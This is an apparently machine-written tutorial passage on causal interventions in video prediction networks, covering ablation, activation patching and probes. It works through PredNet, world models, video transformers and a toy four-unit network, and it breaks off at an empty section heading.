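# Causal interventions on hidden units in video prediction models

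## Video prediction networks and what it means for a unit to drive the output

A video prediction model is a neural network that receives part of a video and estimates a missing part, most often the next frame. The training data doesn't need labels, because the correct answer is already in the video. Roboticists use these models to plan movements, and neuroscientists use them as stand-ins for a visual system. Between input and output, the network computes very many intermediate values. Each is a *unit*, comparable to the activity of one neuron, and all the units at one layer or one moment make up the *hidden state*.

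Training specifies what a video prediction network should output, but not what its hidden units encode. A unit might encode where a ball is, how fast it is moving, where it will be in half a second, or something nobody has a name for. Researchers investigate this with causal interventions, in which they change the activity of some units while the network runs and measure how the output changes. They can remove activity (ablation), swap it between two videos (activation patching), or add to it (stimulation). All three methods require some idea of what the network outputs and what it means for a unit to affect that output.

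### PredNet: predicting the next frame

Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2016), in *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning*, built a network called PredNet around an idea from neuroscience, that each level of the brain predicts its own input and passes upward only the part it got wrong. PredNet is a stack of layers (four in the version for street video), and every layer has four modules:

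- The representation module R is recurrent, meaning that it carries activity over from one frame to the next.
- The prediction module Â computes from R what the layer's input is about to be.
- The target module A holds the actual input. In the bottom layer that is the real frame; higher up it is a processed version of the errors from the layer below.
- The error module E holds the difference, with overshoots and undershoots in separate units: E = [ReLU(A − Â); ReLU(Â − A)], where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

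The network makes two passes for each frame. The first goes down the stack and updates every R from that module's previous activity, the previous error and the R of the layer above. The second goes up, computing each prediction, comparing it with the target and sending the error to the layer above. The prediction of a frame therefore uses only earlier frames. Training reduces the summed activity of the error units, and the versions that predicted best were mostly those that counted only the bottom layer's errors.

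PredNet's first prediction is a uniform field, since all its units start at zero. Its second is a blurry copy of the first frame, because one frame contains no motion. The predictions start to move only after that. To predict further ahead, researchers feed the model's predictions back in place of new frames. A sequence of predictions made this way is a *rollout*, and the number of steps ahead is the *horizon*.

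Much of a street looks the same a tenth of a second later, so units that hold only the current appearance of the scene can do a lot to keep prediction error low. On dashboard videos from Los Angeles, PredNet's mean squared pixel error was 0.00313, against 0.00795 for repeating the last frame, which is about two and a half times as high. On computer-generated rotating faces, the errors were 0.0152 and 0.125, a difference of about eight times. *A spatiotemporal style transfer algorithm for dynamic visual stimulus generation* discusses the debate about whether PredNet extracts any high-level content or only predicts low-level optical flow, the local drift of the image.

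### Recurrent world models: predicting hidden features

A network can also predict its own compressed description of the next frame instead of the pixels. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) uses two networks for this. The first, V, compresses each frame into a short list of numbers, z (32 of them for a car-racing game). The second, M, is a recurrent network that takes z, the player's action and its own hidden state h, and outputs a probability distribution over the next z. To generate a rollout, one samples a z from that distribution and feeds it back into M in place of V's output.

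Ha and Schmidhuber describe z as a representation of one moment and h as information about what to expect. As evidence, they report that a controller given only z averaged 632 points over 100 driving tracks, while one given both z and h averaged 906. This shows that h is useful for driving, but it is less clear that h holds a forecast. It might equally hold the car's current speed, which is hard to tell from a single still frame and would also help the controller take corners.

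*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) splits the model's state into two parts: a deterministic part h, which helps the model remember, and a random part s, which lets it represent several possible futures. At each step, the model computes h from the previous h, s and action. If a new frame has arrived, an encoder uses it in choosing s. Otherwise, the model samples s based on h alone. A separate observation model turns h and s into an image. *Clockwork Variational Autoencoders* (2021), which builds on this design, uses the standard terms "posterior" for the prediction of s that uses the new frame and "prior" for the one that doesn't.

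This design is convenient for interventions because the same image-generating network lets us measure an effect in two ways. A *readout* is any output on which we measure an effect. The network can give a *present readout*, which shows the scene as it is now, or a *forecast*, if we first run the state forward a few steps.

### Video transformers: filling in what is missing

Transformers cut their input into patches and use an operation called attention to share information between them. *VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) cuts clips into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep, then hides 90 to 95 percent of them. It hides the same positions in every frame because the network could otherwise copy a missing block from a neighboring frame. An encoder processes the visible blocks, a decoder fills in the missing pixels, and training reduces the squared error. This is prediction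 only in a loose sense, because the visible blocks come from the whole clip and the network can use later frames to fill in earlier ones.

V-JEPA 2, by Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, also fills in missing patches, but it predicts features instead of pixels. Training minimises

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

where y is the full clip, x is the clip with patches removed, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Δ marks the missing positions. The target comes from Ē, a copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of E's, and training does not adjust the network through the target. Without these precautions the encoder could collapse, for instance by giving the same output for every video, which would make prediction trivially easy. The attraction of predicting features is that they can omit what nobody could predict, such as the exact position of each blade of grass.

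Assran and colleagues trained an encoder on more than a million hours of video, froze it, and then trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot footage. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the features of the next frame from earlier frames and the robot's actions, so it is a forecaster in the strict sense.

The split between encoder and predictor matters for interpreting the experiments. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied the frozen encoders of V-JEPA 2 and a successor of VideoMAE. They did not use V-JEPA 2's predictor. Their readout was a *probe*, a small classifier or regression trained afterwards to read some quantity from the hidden state.

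*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that video generators keep no explicit recurrent hidden state. They append each predicted frame to the sequence, and the sequence of frames serves as the state. This makes it much less obvious than in PredNet where to look for what the network carries from one step to the next.

### A toy network

An example with four units is enough to make the remaining ideas exact. A ball moves along a line at constant speed, and a network receives its last two positions, 8 and then 10. Unit p copies the latest position, so p = 10. Units v1, v2 and c each subtract the earlier position from the later one, so v1 = v2 = c = 2.

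The network outputs a present readout, p, and a forecast k steps ahead, p + k(v1 + v2)/2. The forecast is 12 for one step and 16 for three. Neither output depends on c, and no other unit does either. A unit like c is plausible because an objective that scores only the output does not penalise activity that never reaches it.

| Change | Present readout | Forecast, 1 step | Forecast, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
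| none | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| p set to 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| v1 set to 0 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| c set to 0 | 10 | 12 | 16 |

### The causal effect of a unit

The causal effect of setting a unit to a value is the readout with the unit set to that value, minus the readout without the change, averaged over videos:

effect = average over videos of [readout with the unit set to a − readout without the change]

For the video in the table, setting v1 to 0 has an effect of −1 on the one-step forecast, −3 on the three-step forecast and 0 on the present readout. *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018) defines the effect in the same way, as the probability of an outcome with the intervention minus its probability without it. An intervention can also add to a unit's value instead of replacing it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes the causal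 effect of increasing a neuron by a small amount while the input is held fixed.

*Neural Network Attributions* (2019) writes E[y | do(x = α)] for the average output y when the experimenter sets x to α. The "do" distinguishes this from observing that x already equals α. Among the toy videos that end with the ball at 10, c is 0 only when the ball stands still, and the one-step forecast is then 10. But setting c to 0 while the ball moves leaves the forecast at 12. Someone who only recorded activity would see a perfect relation between c and the forecast and could easily mistake c for its cause.

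Neural networks are unusually good subjects for this sort of work. A patient either takes a drug or doesn't, and nobody ever observes both outcomes in the same patient at the same moment. A network can process the same video twice, once with the change and once without, and the difference is exact. (In models that draw random numbers, like those of Ha and Schmidhuber or Hafner and colleagues, one has to use the same draws in both runs, or average over many.)

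An average effect of zero is weak evidence that a unit does nothing, because effects in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose half the balls move right at speed 2 and half move left at speed 2. Setting v1 to 0 lowers the one-step forecast by 1 for the first half and raises it by 1 for the second, so the average effect is zero even though v1 affects the forecast in every video. If the readout is instead the size of the forecast's error, setting v1 to 0 raises it from 0 to 1 in both halves, and the average effect is 1.

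### Necessity and sufficiency

"Unit v1 drives the forecast" can mean two things. Units are *necessary* for an output if removing their information makes the output disappear. They are *sufficient* if inserting their activity into a run that lacked the output produces it.

In the toy network, unit p is necessary but not sufficient for a one-step forecast of exactly 12. Without p, the forecast drops to 2. But setting p to 10 in a run where a different ball stands still at 4 changes the forecast to only 10, because the velocity units still hold 0.

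A looser output is a forecast that the ball will move right at all. Unit v1 is not necessary for this output, because with v1 at 0 the forecast is still 11, to the right of 10, due to v2. But v1 is sufficient, because setting it to 2 in a run where the ball stands still at 10 moves the forecast to 11. Whenever two units contribute to the same output, removing one of them can understate its effect. Whether a unit counts as necessary or sufficient also depends on how the output is worded, so the wording should be fixed before the experiment is run.

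Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested both directions, though in a transformer that counts objects in still images rather than predicting video. They paired an image of two objects with a copy that lacked one of them, then moved the activity at the shared object's patch from one run to the other. In the middle layers, moving activity from the two-object run into the one-object run, a test of sufficiency, changed the answer from 1 to 2. Moving activity the other way changed the answer from 2 to 1.

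The second result is only rough evidence of necessity. The transplant replaces the information "two" with "one", so the answer may have changed because of what was added rather than what was removed.

### Decodable and used

A probe measures whether a quantity can be read from the hidden state, but the network may not rely on what the probe finds. In the toy network, the probes "velocity = c" and "velocity = v1" are both right on every video. Probing therefore cannot separate the two units, even though changing one of them alters every forecast and changing the other has no effect.

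*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives two reasons why high probe accuracy does not imply causal relevance. The probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the quantity, or the network may encode the quantity but never use it in later layers. Unit c is an example of the second case. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result in language models, where interventions showed that many of the features used by a probe for truthful and deceptive answers were readouts rather than drivers of behaviour.

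Lotter and colleagues used regression to decode the rotation speed of faces from PredNet's R units, and later the steering angle of a car. With 1,000 labelled examples, they could explain 74 percent of the variance in steering angle. These results show that the units contain the information. The baseline was a PredNet with random weights, and they expected better-than-chance decoding even from that. Training did improve the decoding, especially for the speed of rotation out of the image plane, which is a reason to suspect that the network uses speed to predict, but only an intervention could confirm it.

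Probe accuracy and causal effect can differ in either direction. In Huang and Chang's counting network, probes decoded the count from the object patches of the final layers with over 90 percent accuracy, but transplanting those patches did not change the network's answer. Transplanting the same patches in the middle layers did change the answer, even though probes decoded the count poorly there. Huang and Chang confirmed the general pattern on 20 image pairs.

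A unit can drive an output even when a probe gets little from it, as a small change to the toy network shows. Suppose that, on each video, the network adds a large random number to v1 and subtracts the same number from v2. The forecast does not change, because the two cancel in the sum. A probe that reads v1 alone now does badly, but setting v1 to 0 still shifts the forecast.

Huang and Chang's network also has a summary patch that collects information for the final answer. Probes could read the count from this patch by the middle layers, but transplanting the patch changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the other patches are still writing to it in between, and that this later information overrides the transplant. Whether changing a unit affects the output can therefore depend on the layer where the change is made.

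### What a causal claim has to name

Intervening on a hidden unit shows whether it drives the forecast only if the effect is measured on the forecast itself. Suppose a researcher attaches the probe "velocity = c" to the toy network and then sets c to 5. The probe then outputs a velocity of 5, which looks like successful steering, but every forecast is unchanged. The same caution applies to Joseph and colleagues' interventions on frozen encoders, because a change in a probe's output does not establish that the model's own forecast would change.

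A causal claim about a unit has to specify the units, the change, the videos and the readout. For example, "Setting v1 to 0 lowers the one-step forecast by 1 for balls moving right at speed 2, and does not change the present readout" specifies all four, so anyone can check it, whereas "Unit v1 encodes velocity" specifies only the unit.

In *Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos*, Ye, Wessel and Franken (2025) studied PredNet units whose activity depends on which side of an edge the object is on. They report that, for videos with moving objects, ablating these units raises the prediction error more than ablating the same number of other units. This finding does not cover still scenes or forecasts ten steps ahead.

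In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) study a recurrent network that is related to video prediction models but receives the positions and velocities of two colliding discs as numbers instead of video. They limit every result to a domain Ω = Ω_state × Ω_int × Ω_time, which specifies the situations they tested, the kinds and sizes of change they made, and the times at which they made them. A velocity edit that works at the seventh time step therefore supports a claim only about velocity edits of that size near that step. Position edits need a separate test, and in this network they failed the controls.

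## Ablation: removing units and measuring the loss in prediction

In an ablation experiment, a researcher replaces a unit's activity with a value that carries no information about the current video and measures how much worse the network's predictions become. If the predictions do not get worse, either the network does not use the unit for those videos or other units perform the same function. If they do get worse, the unit contributed to them, but the rise in error alone does not show what it contributed.

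### What to put in place of the activity

A unit always has some value, so removing its activity means choosing a replacement. There are three common choices:

- *Zero ablation* sets the unit to 0. This shows what the network outputs without any contribution from the unit.
- *Mean ablation* sets the unit to its average over a dataset. The unit keeps its usual contribution, so this shows how much the output depends on whatever is particular to the current video.
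- *Resample ablation* gives the unit the value it had on another video, chosen at random. The value is a realistic one, so this shows how much it matters that the value belongs to the current video.

In the toy network of the previous section, setting c to 0 left the one-step forecast at 12, while setting v1 to 0 lowered it to 11 and setting p to 0 lowered it to 2. These drops make p look ten times as important as v1, partly because the replacement value was zero. Suppose the ball's latest position takes each whole value from 0 to 10 equally often across the dataset, so the mean of p is 5. Setting p to 5 lowers the forecast to 7, a drop half as large as before. The other half came from removing the average position, which is the same for every video and so carries no information about this ball.

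If as many balls move left as right at the same speeds, the mean of v1 is 0, so zero ablation and mean ablation of v1 are the same operation.

The replacement also affects the error over a whole dataset. The intact toy network makes no errors, so ablating p makes the forecast wrong by exactly the distance between p and its replacement.

| Replacement for p | Forecast for this video | Mean squared error over all videos |
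|---|---|---|
| none | 12 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 35 |
| dataset mean, 5 | 7 | 10 |
| p from a random video (here 4) | 6 | 20 |

The 10 in the third row is the variance of p. Zero ablation adds the square of the mean, 25. Resample ablation doubles the variance, because the true position and the replacement both vary. These three numbers describe the same unit in the same network, so it makes no sense to compare a mean ablation in one study with a resample ablation in another. (Any of the three can also create an off-distribution state, a hidden state that no real video would produce.)

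### Border-ownership units in PredNet

Ye and colleagues used zero ablation on PredNet to study border ownership, a property of some neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. A visual neuron responds to a small part of the scene, its receptive field. Suppose that part contains an edge, with light on the left and dark on the right. The edge could be the right side of a light square or the left side of a dark one. A border-ownership neuron responds more strongly in one case than the other, even though the pixels in its receptive field are identical.

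To look for such units in PredNet, they first measured each unit's receptive field by presenting gray images with a single black or white pixel, one image for each color at each of the 128 × 160 positions. They kept only candidate units whose receptive field included the center of the image and fitted within 20 pixels of it. Then they presented squares 50 pixels wide with one border running through the center, so that no other border could fall inside a candidate's receptive field. They varied the square's orientation (ten in all), its contrast, and which side of the central border it was on, and showed each image for 20 time steps.

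For each orientation, they computed a border-ownership index:

BOI = [R(1,a) − R(0,a) + R(1,b) − R(0,b)] / [R(1,a) + R(0,a) + R(1,b) + R(0,b)]

R is the unit's average response, 1 and 0 stand for the side the square is on, and a and b stand for the two contrasts. A unit that responds only to the contrast at the edge scores zero, because moving the square to the other side doesn't change its response. Ye and colleagues averaged the index over orientations, treating each one as a direction, and compared the result with 5,000 versions with the side labels shuffled. They counted a candidate as a border-ownership unit if its p-value was below 0.05, a test that about 5 percent of candidates would pass by chance.

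| PredNet modules | Border-ownership units among candidates |
|---|---|
| E0 (errors, bottom layer) | 8.7% (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 12%) |
| E1, E2, E3 (errors, higher layers) | 20 to 40% |
| R0 (representation, bottom layer) | not substantially above chance |
| R1, R2 | substantially above chance |
| R3 | very few candidates |

If 8.7 percent of the candidates in E0, the bottom layer, pass and nearly 5 percent would pass by chance, more than half of the border-ownership units there may be false positives. In the higher error modules, the same calculation gives a false-positive share of between about a tenth and a fifth.

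Ye and colleagues also trained a new PredNet on sequences of identical frames, made by repeating each frame of the original driving videos ten times. The architecture and images were the same, but the network only had to reproduce the frame it had just received. It developed no significant share of border-ownership units in either the error or the representation modules. A PredNet trained on videos at half the frame rate did develop border-ownership units.

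This control shows that training on moving video produces the units, while training on still images doesn't. But it doesn't show that the trained network uses them to predict. The network trained on still frames may well lack many other things too, since copying a frame is a much easier task, and border ownership could be a by-product of something else that moving video requires. Testing whether the units contribute to the predictions requires removing them.

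### Measuring the rise in error

In each module separately, Ye and colleagues set the activity of some border-ownership units to 0 throughout a video. As a comparison, they did the same to an equal number of candidates that had failed the test for border ownership. They call the measure of damage the relative prediction error:

RPE = (MSE after ablation − MSE before ablation) / MSE before ablation

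MSE is the mean squared difference between the predicted frame and the real one, over all pixels and time steps. If ablation raises it from 0.010 to 0.011, the RPE is 0.1, a rise of 10 percent. The MSE was calculated from the frames and not from the activity of the error units. This matters because setting error units to zero would automatically lower an error calculated from their activity.

Dividing by the original error makes it possible to average over videos of different difficulty, but the same absolute increase in error then gives a larger RPE on a video that the network predicts well. The RPE is undefined for the toy network, which predicts perfectly, because its original error is zero.

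The number of ablated units, n, ran from 1 up to the size of the smaller group. For each n, they drew ten random selections of units and ten samples of ten videos, and averaged the RPE within each sample. They then fitted a straight line through the origin,

RPE = k·n + noise,

separately for the border-ownership units and for the others. The slope k is the average rise in relative error for each additional unit removed. To test whether the two slopes differed, they resampled the data points 10,000 times and fitted both lines again each time.

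The straight line is a simplification, because if the units are redundant, removing the first few might worsen prediction only a little and removing the last few might worsen it a lot. The p-values also deserve some caution, because the resampling treats the data points as separate observations although they come from the same videos and the same pool of units. A significant difference in slope is good evidence about the units in this trained PredNet, but the test does not cover variation between trained PredNets.

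Equal numbers alone don't make the comparison fair. Zero ablation changes a unit by exactly as much as the unit was active, so ablating a very active unit is a bigger intervention than ablating a quiet one. If border-ownership units simply respond more to these videos, they will do more damage for that reason alone. Ye and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on groups matched for responsiveness:

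1. For every unit, they squared its response and averaged it over the videos and time steps.
2. They drew 1,000 pairs of equally large random subsets, one from each group of units.
3. They kept the pair with the smallest differences in mean and median, scored as (difference in means)² + (difference in medians)².
4. If either of two statistical tests still gave a p-value of 0.5 or less for a difference between the subsets, they made the subsets one unit smaller and started again.

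The threshold of 0.5 is much stricter than the usual 0.05, because here the aim was to have no detectable difference.

### Results on squares and natural video

Each of the simplest videos showed one gray square crossing the image at constant speed in one of 40 directions. In most modules, ablating border-ownership units raised the prediction error significantly more than ablating the other candidate units. The pattern was the same in groups matched for average response, so a difference in average response does not explain it.

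The next set of videos contained one to five squares of random sizes, moving in random directions at up to two pixels per frame along each axis. Border-ownership units again typically contributed more to prediction than the others. PredNet was not trained on videos of drifting squares, so the effect is not limited to the kind of scene it learned from.

Results were much weaker for the 41 natural videos, which came from the same collection of driving footage as the training data but were not used in training. The increases in error were smaller overall, and Ye and colleagues report a larger effect of border-ownership units only in module E2, using the unmatched groups. In their preprint, they show the matched test on natural video only for E2 and say that it lacked the statistical power for a precise estimate. Greater responsiveness could therefore still explain the effect on natural video.

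Ye and colleagues attribute the small effects to how complex and varied the natural videos are. The scale of the intervention probably contributes too. They had identified 133 border-ownership units among the 245,760 units in module E2, about one in 1,800. All 133 have receptive fields within 20 pixels of the center, an area that covers about 6 percent of the image. PredNet is a convolutional network and applies the same filters at every position, so similar units for the rest of the image stayed intact. The MSE averages over the whole frame. In the videos with one square, the square always passed through the center, but in a street scene much of the error may arise elsewhere.

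The experiment may understate how much PredNet relies on border ownership in natural scenes, since nobody has removed all the units that carry it. But the study's title, *Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos*, is broader than the matched comparisons support, because they establish the effect only for moving squares.

The comparison also provides little evidence about the representation modules, which generate the prediction and are therefore a more natural place to look for a forecast than the error modules. R1, R2 and R3 had too few suitable units for the ablation. That left the four error modules and R0, and border-ownership units in R0 were hardly more common than expected by chance.

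The error units still affect the next prediction through the R modules. An error unit is at 0 whenever the prediction was right, or wrong in the opposite direction. Setting it to 0 therefore affects the rest of the network as if that error had not occurred, and PredNet misses a correction it would otherwise have made. Ye and colleagues suggest that border-ownership signals in the brain might partly represent prediction errors too. For PredNet, the most direct reading of the ablation is that corrections from these units improve predictions of later frames more than corrections from other units do.

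### General damage and specific roles

Even a well-matched rise in error doesn't establish what the ablated units do. If a unit carried the scene's overall brightness into every predicted pixel, ablating it would greatly increase next-frame error for still and moving scenes alike. The MSE combines errors in brightness, texture, position and motion into one number, so a rise may reflect general damage instead of the loss of one specific function.

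The comparison in PredNet rules out several kinds of general damage as explanations for the result. Both groups had the same number of units, so the result can't be the effect of removing any n units. Both groups also came from the same module and had receptive fields at the same place in the image, so the result can't be due to only one group responding to the part of the scene that contained the square. In the matched groups, the interventions were also of similar size.

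However, they did not match the units' influence on later stages. Two units can respond identically and still differ in how strongly the rest of the network depends on them. If the toy forecast were p + 0.9·v1 + 0.1·v2, both velocity units would have the same activity on every video, but zeroing v1 would lower the forecast by 1.8 and zeroing v2 by only 0.2. One could match units by the strength of their outgoing connections, or by how much ablating them damages an output unrelated to border ownership.

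The experiment also doesn't isolate border ownership from whatever else these units encode. Ablation removes a unit's entire activity, and a unit that is selective for border ownership may also be selective for other features, such as the direction of motion. The result supports the claim that units with border-ownership selectivity contribute more to prediction, but it doesn't show that the border-ownership information itself is responsible. Ye and colleagues plausibly suggest that this information would help because knowing which pixels belong to one object makes it easier to apply the same motion to all of them, but they acknowledge that their study doesn't establish the mechanism.

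A more specific test would keep the ablation the same and vary the videos. If these units help by grouping an object's pixels, removing them should hurt the prediction of a moving square more than the prediction of a moving texture with no objects. The additional error should also be concentrated where the object meets the background. The study doesn't include this comparison, because all its artificial videos contained squares and its natural ones often had cars or other objects at the center.

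### Removing connections instead of units

Such a contrast exists for another network. In *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex*, Klavinskis-Whiting, Fristed and colleagues (2025) trained a single layer of 2,592 recurrent units to predict the next frame of wildlife films, 40 milliseconds ahead. They ablated connections between units rather than the units themselves, setting the weight of a connection to the median weight among the excitatory units. This is similar to mean ablation. The units remain active and still receive input from the video, but they lose a particular influence on each other.

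Many of these units respond best to edges of a certain orientation, and units that prefer similar orientations are more likely to have strong connections. Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues removed growing numbers of connections, either between units with similar preferences or between units whose preferences were at right angles. The next-frame error rose more when they removed connections between units with similar preferences (t = 290), and a similar comparison for units that prefer a direction of motion gave t = 382. These values show that the difference is consistent within this network, but not that it is large, because they come from 1,000 random selections of connections for each group and the experimenters could have increased them by drawing more.

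In this network, units that respond alike tend to have stronger connections, and replacing a strong connection with the median is a bigger change than replacing a weak one. Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues replaced equal numbers of connections but describe no matching for strength, so part of the difference may be due to the size of the intervention.

Their test with different videos is more convincing. They ablated connections between units that have similar orientation preferences and receptive fields in line with each other, which should help with long continuous edges. They then measured the increase in the network's own next-frame error for moving bars of different lengths and for moving random dots covering the same total area. The increase grew with area for bars (r = 0.78), but had no significant relation to area for dots (r = 0.18, p = 0.40). A specific role in predicting extended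 edges explains this pattern better than a general difficulty with larger stimuli, which should have made the increase grow with area for both.

*Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction as a model of the mammalian dorsal visual pathway* (Klavinskis-Whiting, King and Harper, 2026) extended this design to three groups of units. The first group predicts the next frame, and each higher group predicts the activity of the group below. The ablation removed all feedback connections from higher groups to lower ones, again without removing any units.

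They measured how this ablation affected memory and the tuning of units. In the memory test, the network received a handwritten digit followed by frames of noise, and they trained a decoder to identify the digit from the hidden state. Removing feedback significantly lowered accuracy after three or more noise frames. With five noise frames, randomly shuffling all the feedback weights was as harmful as removing them, so the learned pattern of connections mattered, not just the presence of feedback. But they trained a new decoder for each condition, so the result concerns what can be decoded from the hidden state, not what the network's own predictions depend on.

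The other test used plaids, patterns made of two overlapping gratings that drift in different directions. Some units respond to the motion of the plaid as a whole, others to the separate gratings. Removing feedback made the first group respond more to the separate gratings. To check for general damage, Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues measured how far each unit's preferred direction for a single grating had moved, and found an average change of only 6.6 degrees. A general loss of direction tuning is therefore unlikely, although some units showed more broadly degraded responses to motion.

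None of these feedback ablations measured the effect on the predicted frames. Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues did find that the full model predicted frames better than a recurrent network without the hierarchy and better than a purely feedforward one, but they had trained those networks separately. A network trained without feedback can learn to compensate for its absence, which a network that loses feedback after training has had no chance to do. The comparison therefore shows what the design adds to the performance that training can reach. Testing how far the trained model's forecasts rely on its feedback would require removing the feedback and measuring the error in the next frame.

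## Activation patching: exchanging activity between two videos

Activation patching is more selective than ablation, which removes everything a unit encodes at once. The experimenter gives the unit the activity it had on a second video, chosen to differ from the first in one respect, such as the direction in which a ball moves. If the forecast shifts towards the forecast for the second video, the unit carries something about that difference, and the network uses it. (Resample ablation is the same operation with the second video chosen at random.)

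### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, wrote a practical guide for language models, and their steps carry over to video:

1. Choose two videos, a donor and a recipient, that differ in the quantity under study.
2. Run the network on the donor and store the activity of its units.
3. Run the network on the recipient and record the readout.
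4. Run the recipient again, but replace the activity of the chosen units with the stored values. The network computes everything after that point as usual.
5. Compare the readout with those of the two unpatched runs.
6. Repeat for other units.

The last step takes one run per unit, and for large networks there are faster approximations based on gradients.

To compare effects across pairs, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change by the largest change one would expect:

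recovery = (patched readout − recipient readout) / (donor readout − recipient readout)

A recovery of 0 means that the patch did not change the readout, and 1 means that the recipient now gives the donor's readout. Recovery is below 0 if the patch moves the readout away from the donor's, and above 1 if it moves the readout past the donor's.

### A minimal pair in the toy network

A minimal pair is two videos that differ only in the quantity under study. For the toy network, the recipient is the earlier clip, in which the ball moves from 8 to 10, and the donor is a clip in which it moves from 12 to 10. Both end on the same frame, so p is 10 in both, but the units v1, v2 and c are 2 in the recipient and −2 in the donor.

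| Activity taken from the donor | Forecast, 1 step | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| none | 12 | 0 |
| v1 and v2 | 8 | 1 |
| v1 only | 10 | 0.5 |
| c | 12 | 0 |
| p | 12 | 0 |

Patching both velocity units changes the three-step forecast from 16 to 4, and patching only one changes it to 10. These raw effects are three times as large as for the one-step forecast, but the recovery scores are the same, which makes the scores convenient for comparing horizons.

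Units c and p both score 0, for different reasons. Unit c differs between the clips, but nothing in the network uses its value. Unit p matters a great deal, as its ablation showed, but it has the same value in both clips, so exchanging it changes nothing. Patching can only find components whose activity differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with a pair of questions about which country Angela Merkel leads and which country Joe Biden leads. Patching between them finds the components that process the person's identity, but not those that make the answer a country.

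Testing p requires a pair with the same velocity and different positions, such as 8 to 10 and 3 to 5. Patching p then moves the forecast from 12 to 7, a recovery of 1. The pair with opposite velocities can't test the present readout either. That readout is 10 in both clips, so computing the recovery score would require dividing by zero.

A more demanding test uses two inputs that differ in several ways and checks whether patching can combine information from both. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) does this with networks that memorise sequences of symbols. Each input contains a different part of a target sequence, and the patch succeeds if the network outputs the whole target. In the toy network, the donor could be a video of a ball moving from 7 to 4. Without patching, the network predicts 1 for the donor and 12 for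 the recipient. Patching v1 and v2 gives 7, the recipient's position plus the donor's velocity, whereas copying the donor's forecast would have given 1.

### Two directions, two questions

Often only one of the two inputs produces the behaviour of interest, and researchers call that one "clean" and the other "corrupted". In a study of how the toy network forecasts motion, the clean clip could show a ball moving from position 8 to position 10, and the corrupted clip a ball at rest at 10. Patching clean activity into the corrupted run tests whether the units are sufficient for the behaviour, and patching corrupted activity into the clean run tests whether they are necessary.

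The two tests can give opposite results, depending on how the network combines its units. The toy network adds the average of v1 and v2 to p. Suppose a second network adds the smaller of the two instead, and a third adds the larger. All three forecast 12 for the moving ball and 10 for the still one.

| Rule | v1 from moving clip into still clip | v1 from still clip into moving clip |
|---|---|---|
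| average | 11 (restores half) | 11 (removes half) |
| smaller value | 10 (restores nothing) | 10 (removes everything) |
| larger value | 12 (restores everything) | 12 (removes nothing) |

With the smaller value, motion requires both units, as in a logical AND, and only patching into the moving clip shows that v1 matters. With the larger value, either unit is enough, as in a logical OR, and only patching into the still clip shows that v1 matters. Heimersheim and Nanda use AND and OR circuits to explain this difference, and warn against treating the two directions as symmetric. They also point out that restoring a late unit can restore the whole behaviour, because its stored activity already reflects what the earlier layers computed from the clean input. A high score for a late unit therefore doesn't mean that the earlier units are unimportant.

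The corrupted input should be realistic. In language models, Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a key word for a similar one with adding random noise to the network's encoding of that word. When they looked for the layers in which GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the peak effect was two to five times as large with noise as with swapped words. They suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal mechanisms. For a video network, a ball that stands still or moves the other way is therefore a safer comparison than a clip covered in static.

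### Choosing the moment and the place

A real video network computes new activity for every frame and every region of the image, so the experimenter has to decide when and where to make the exchange.

The timing of a patch matters most in recurrent networks, where a patch at one frame can affect the computation for every later frame. Suppose the experimenter patches both velocity units of the toy network just after the ball has reached 10, and the network forecasts 8. If real frames continue, the next one shows the ball at 12, the velocity units return to 2, and the patch has changed only one forecast. In a rollout, the network instead receives its forecast of 8 as the next position, computes a velocity of −2 and predicts 6, so the effect of the patch lasts for the whole rollout.

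*Compact but Moving* (2026) studies rollouts in a recurrent model of two moving objects. The two histories share their earlier observations, including the random noise, but differ in an object's velocity at time step 7. The model then runs for 12 steps without new observations that could correct the edit.

One can also patch at every step. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) does this in networks that control robots, replacing the activity throughout one episode with activity recorded in another. If the recipient episode is longer than the recording, the network runs unmodified once the recording ends. Continuous patching is a much stronger intervention than a single exchange because it keeps overwriting whatever the network computes from its current input. A success may therefore only mean that the network can replay the recorded episode.

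Patching is harder when an object is in different places in the two videos, because units in convolutional networks and transformers correspond to particular regions of the image. If the ball is on the left in the donor and on the right in the recipient, patching the left side inserts the activity of a ball where the recipient has only background. The recipient's own ball remains, so the network might predict two balls. The toy pair avoids this problem in the last frame, which is the same in both clips. However, a transformer also holds activity for the earlier frames, where the ball was at 8 in one clip and 12 in the other, so the problem remains there.

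The alternative is to match activity by content, moving it from the object's location in the donor video to the object's location in the recipient. This may also transfer whatever the activity encodes about the old location. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) matches by content in time instead of space. It studies models that answer questions about videos, and patches between a clip and a copy with shuffled frames, moving each frame's activity to the position of the same frame in the other version.

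### What to measure in the predicted frames

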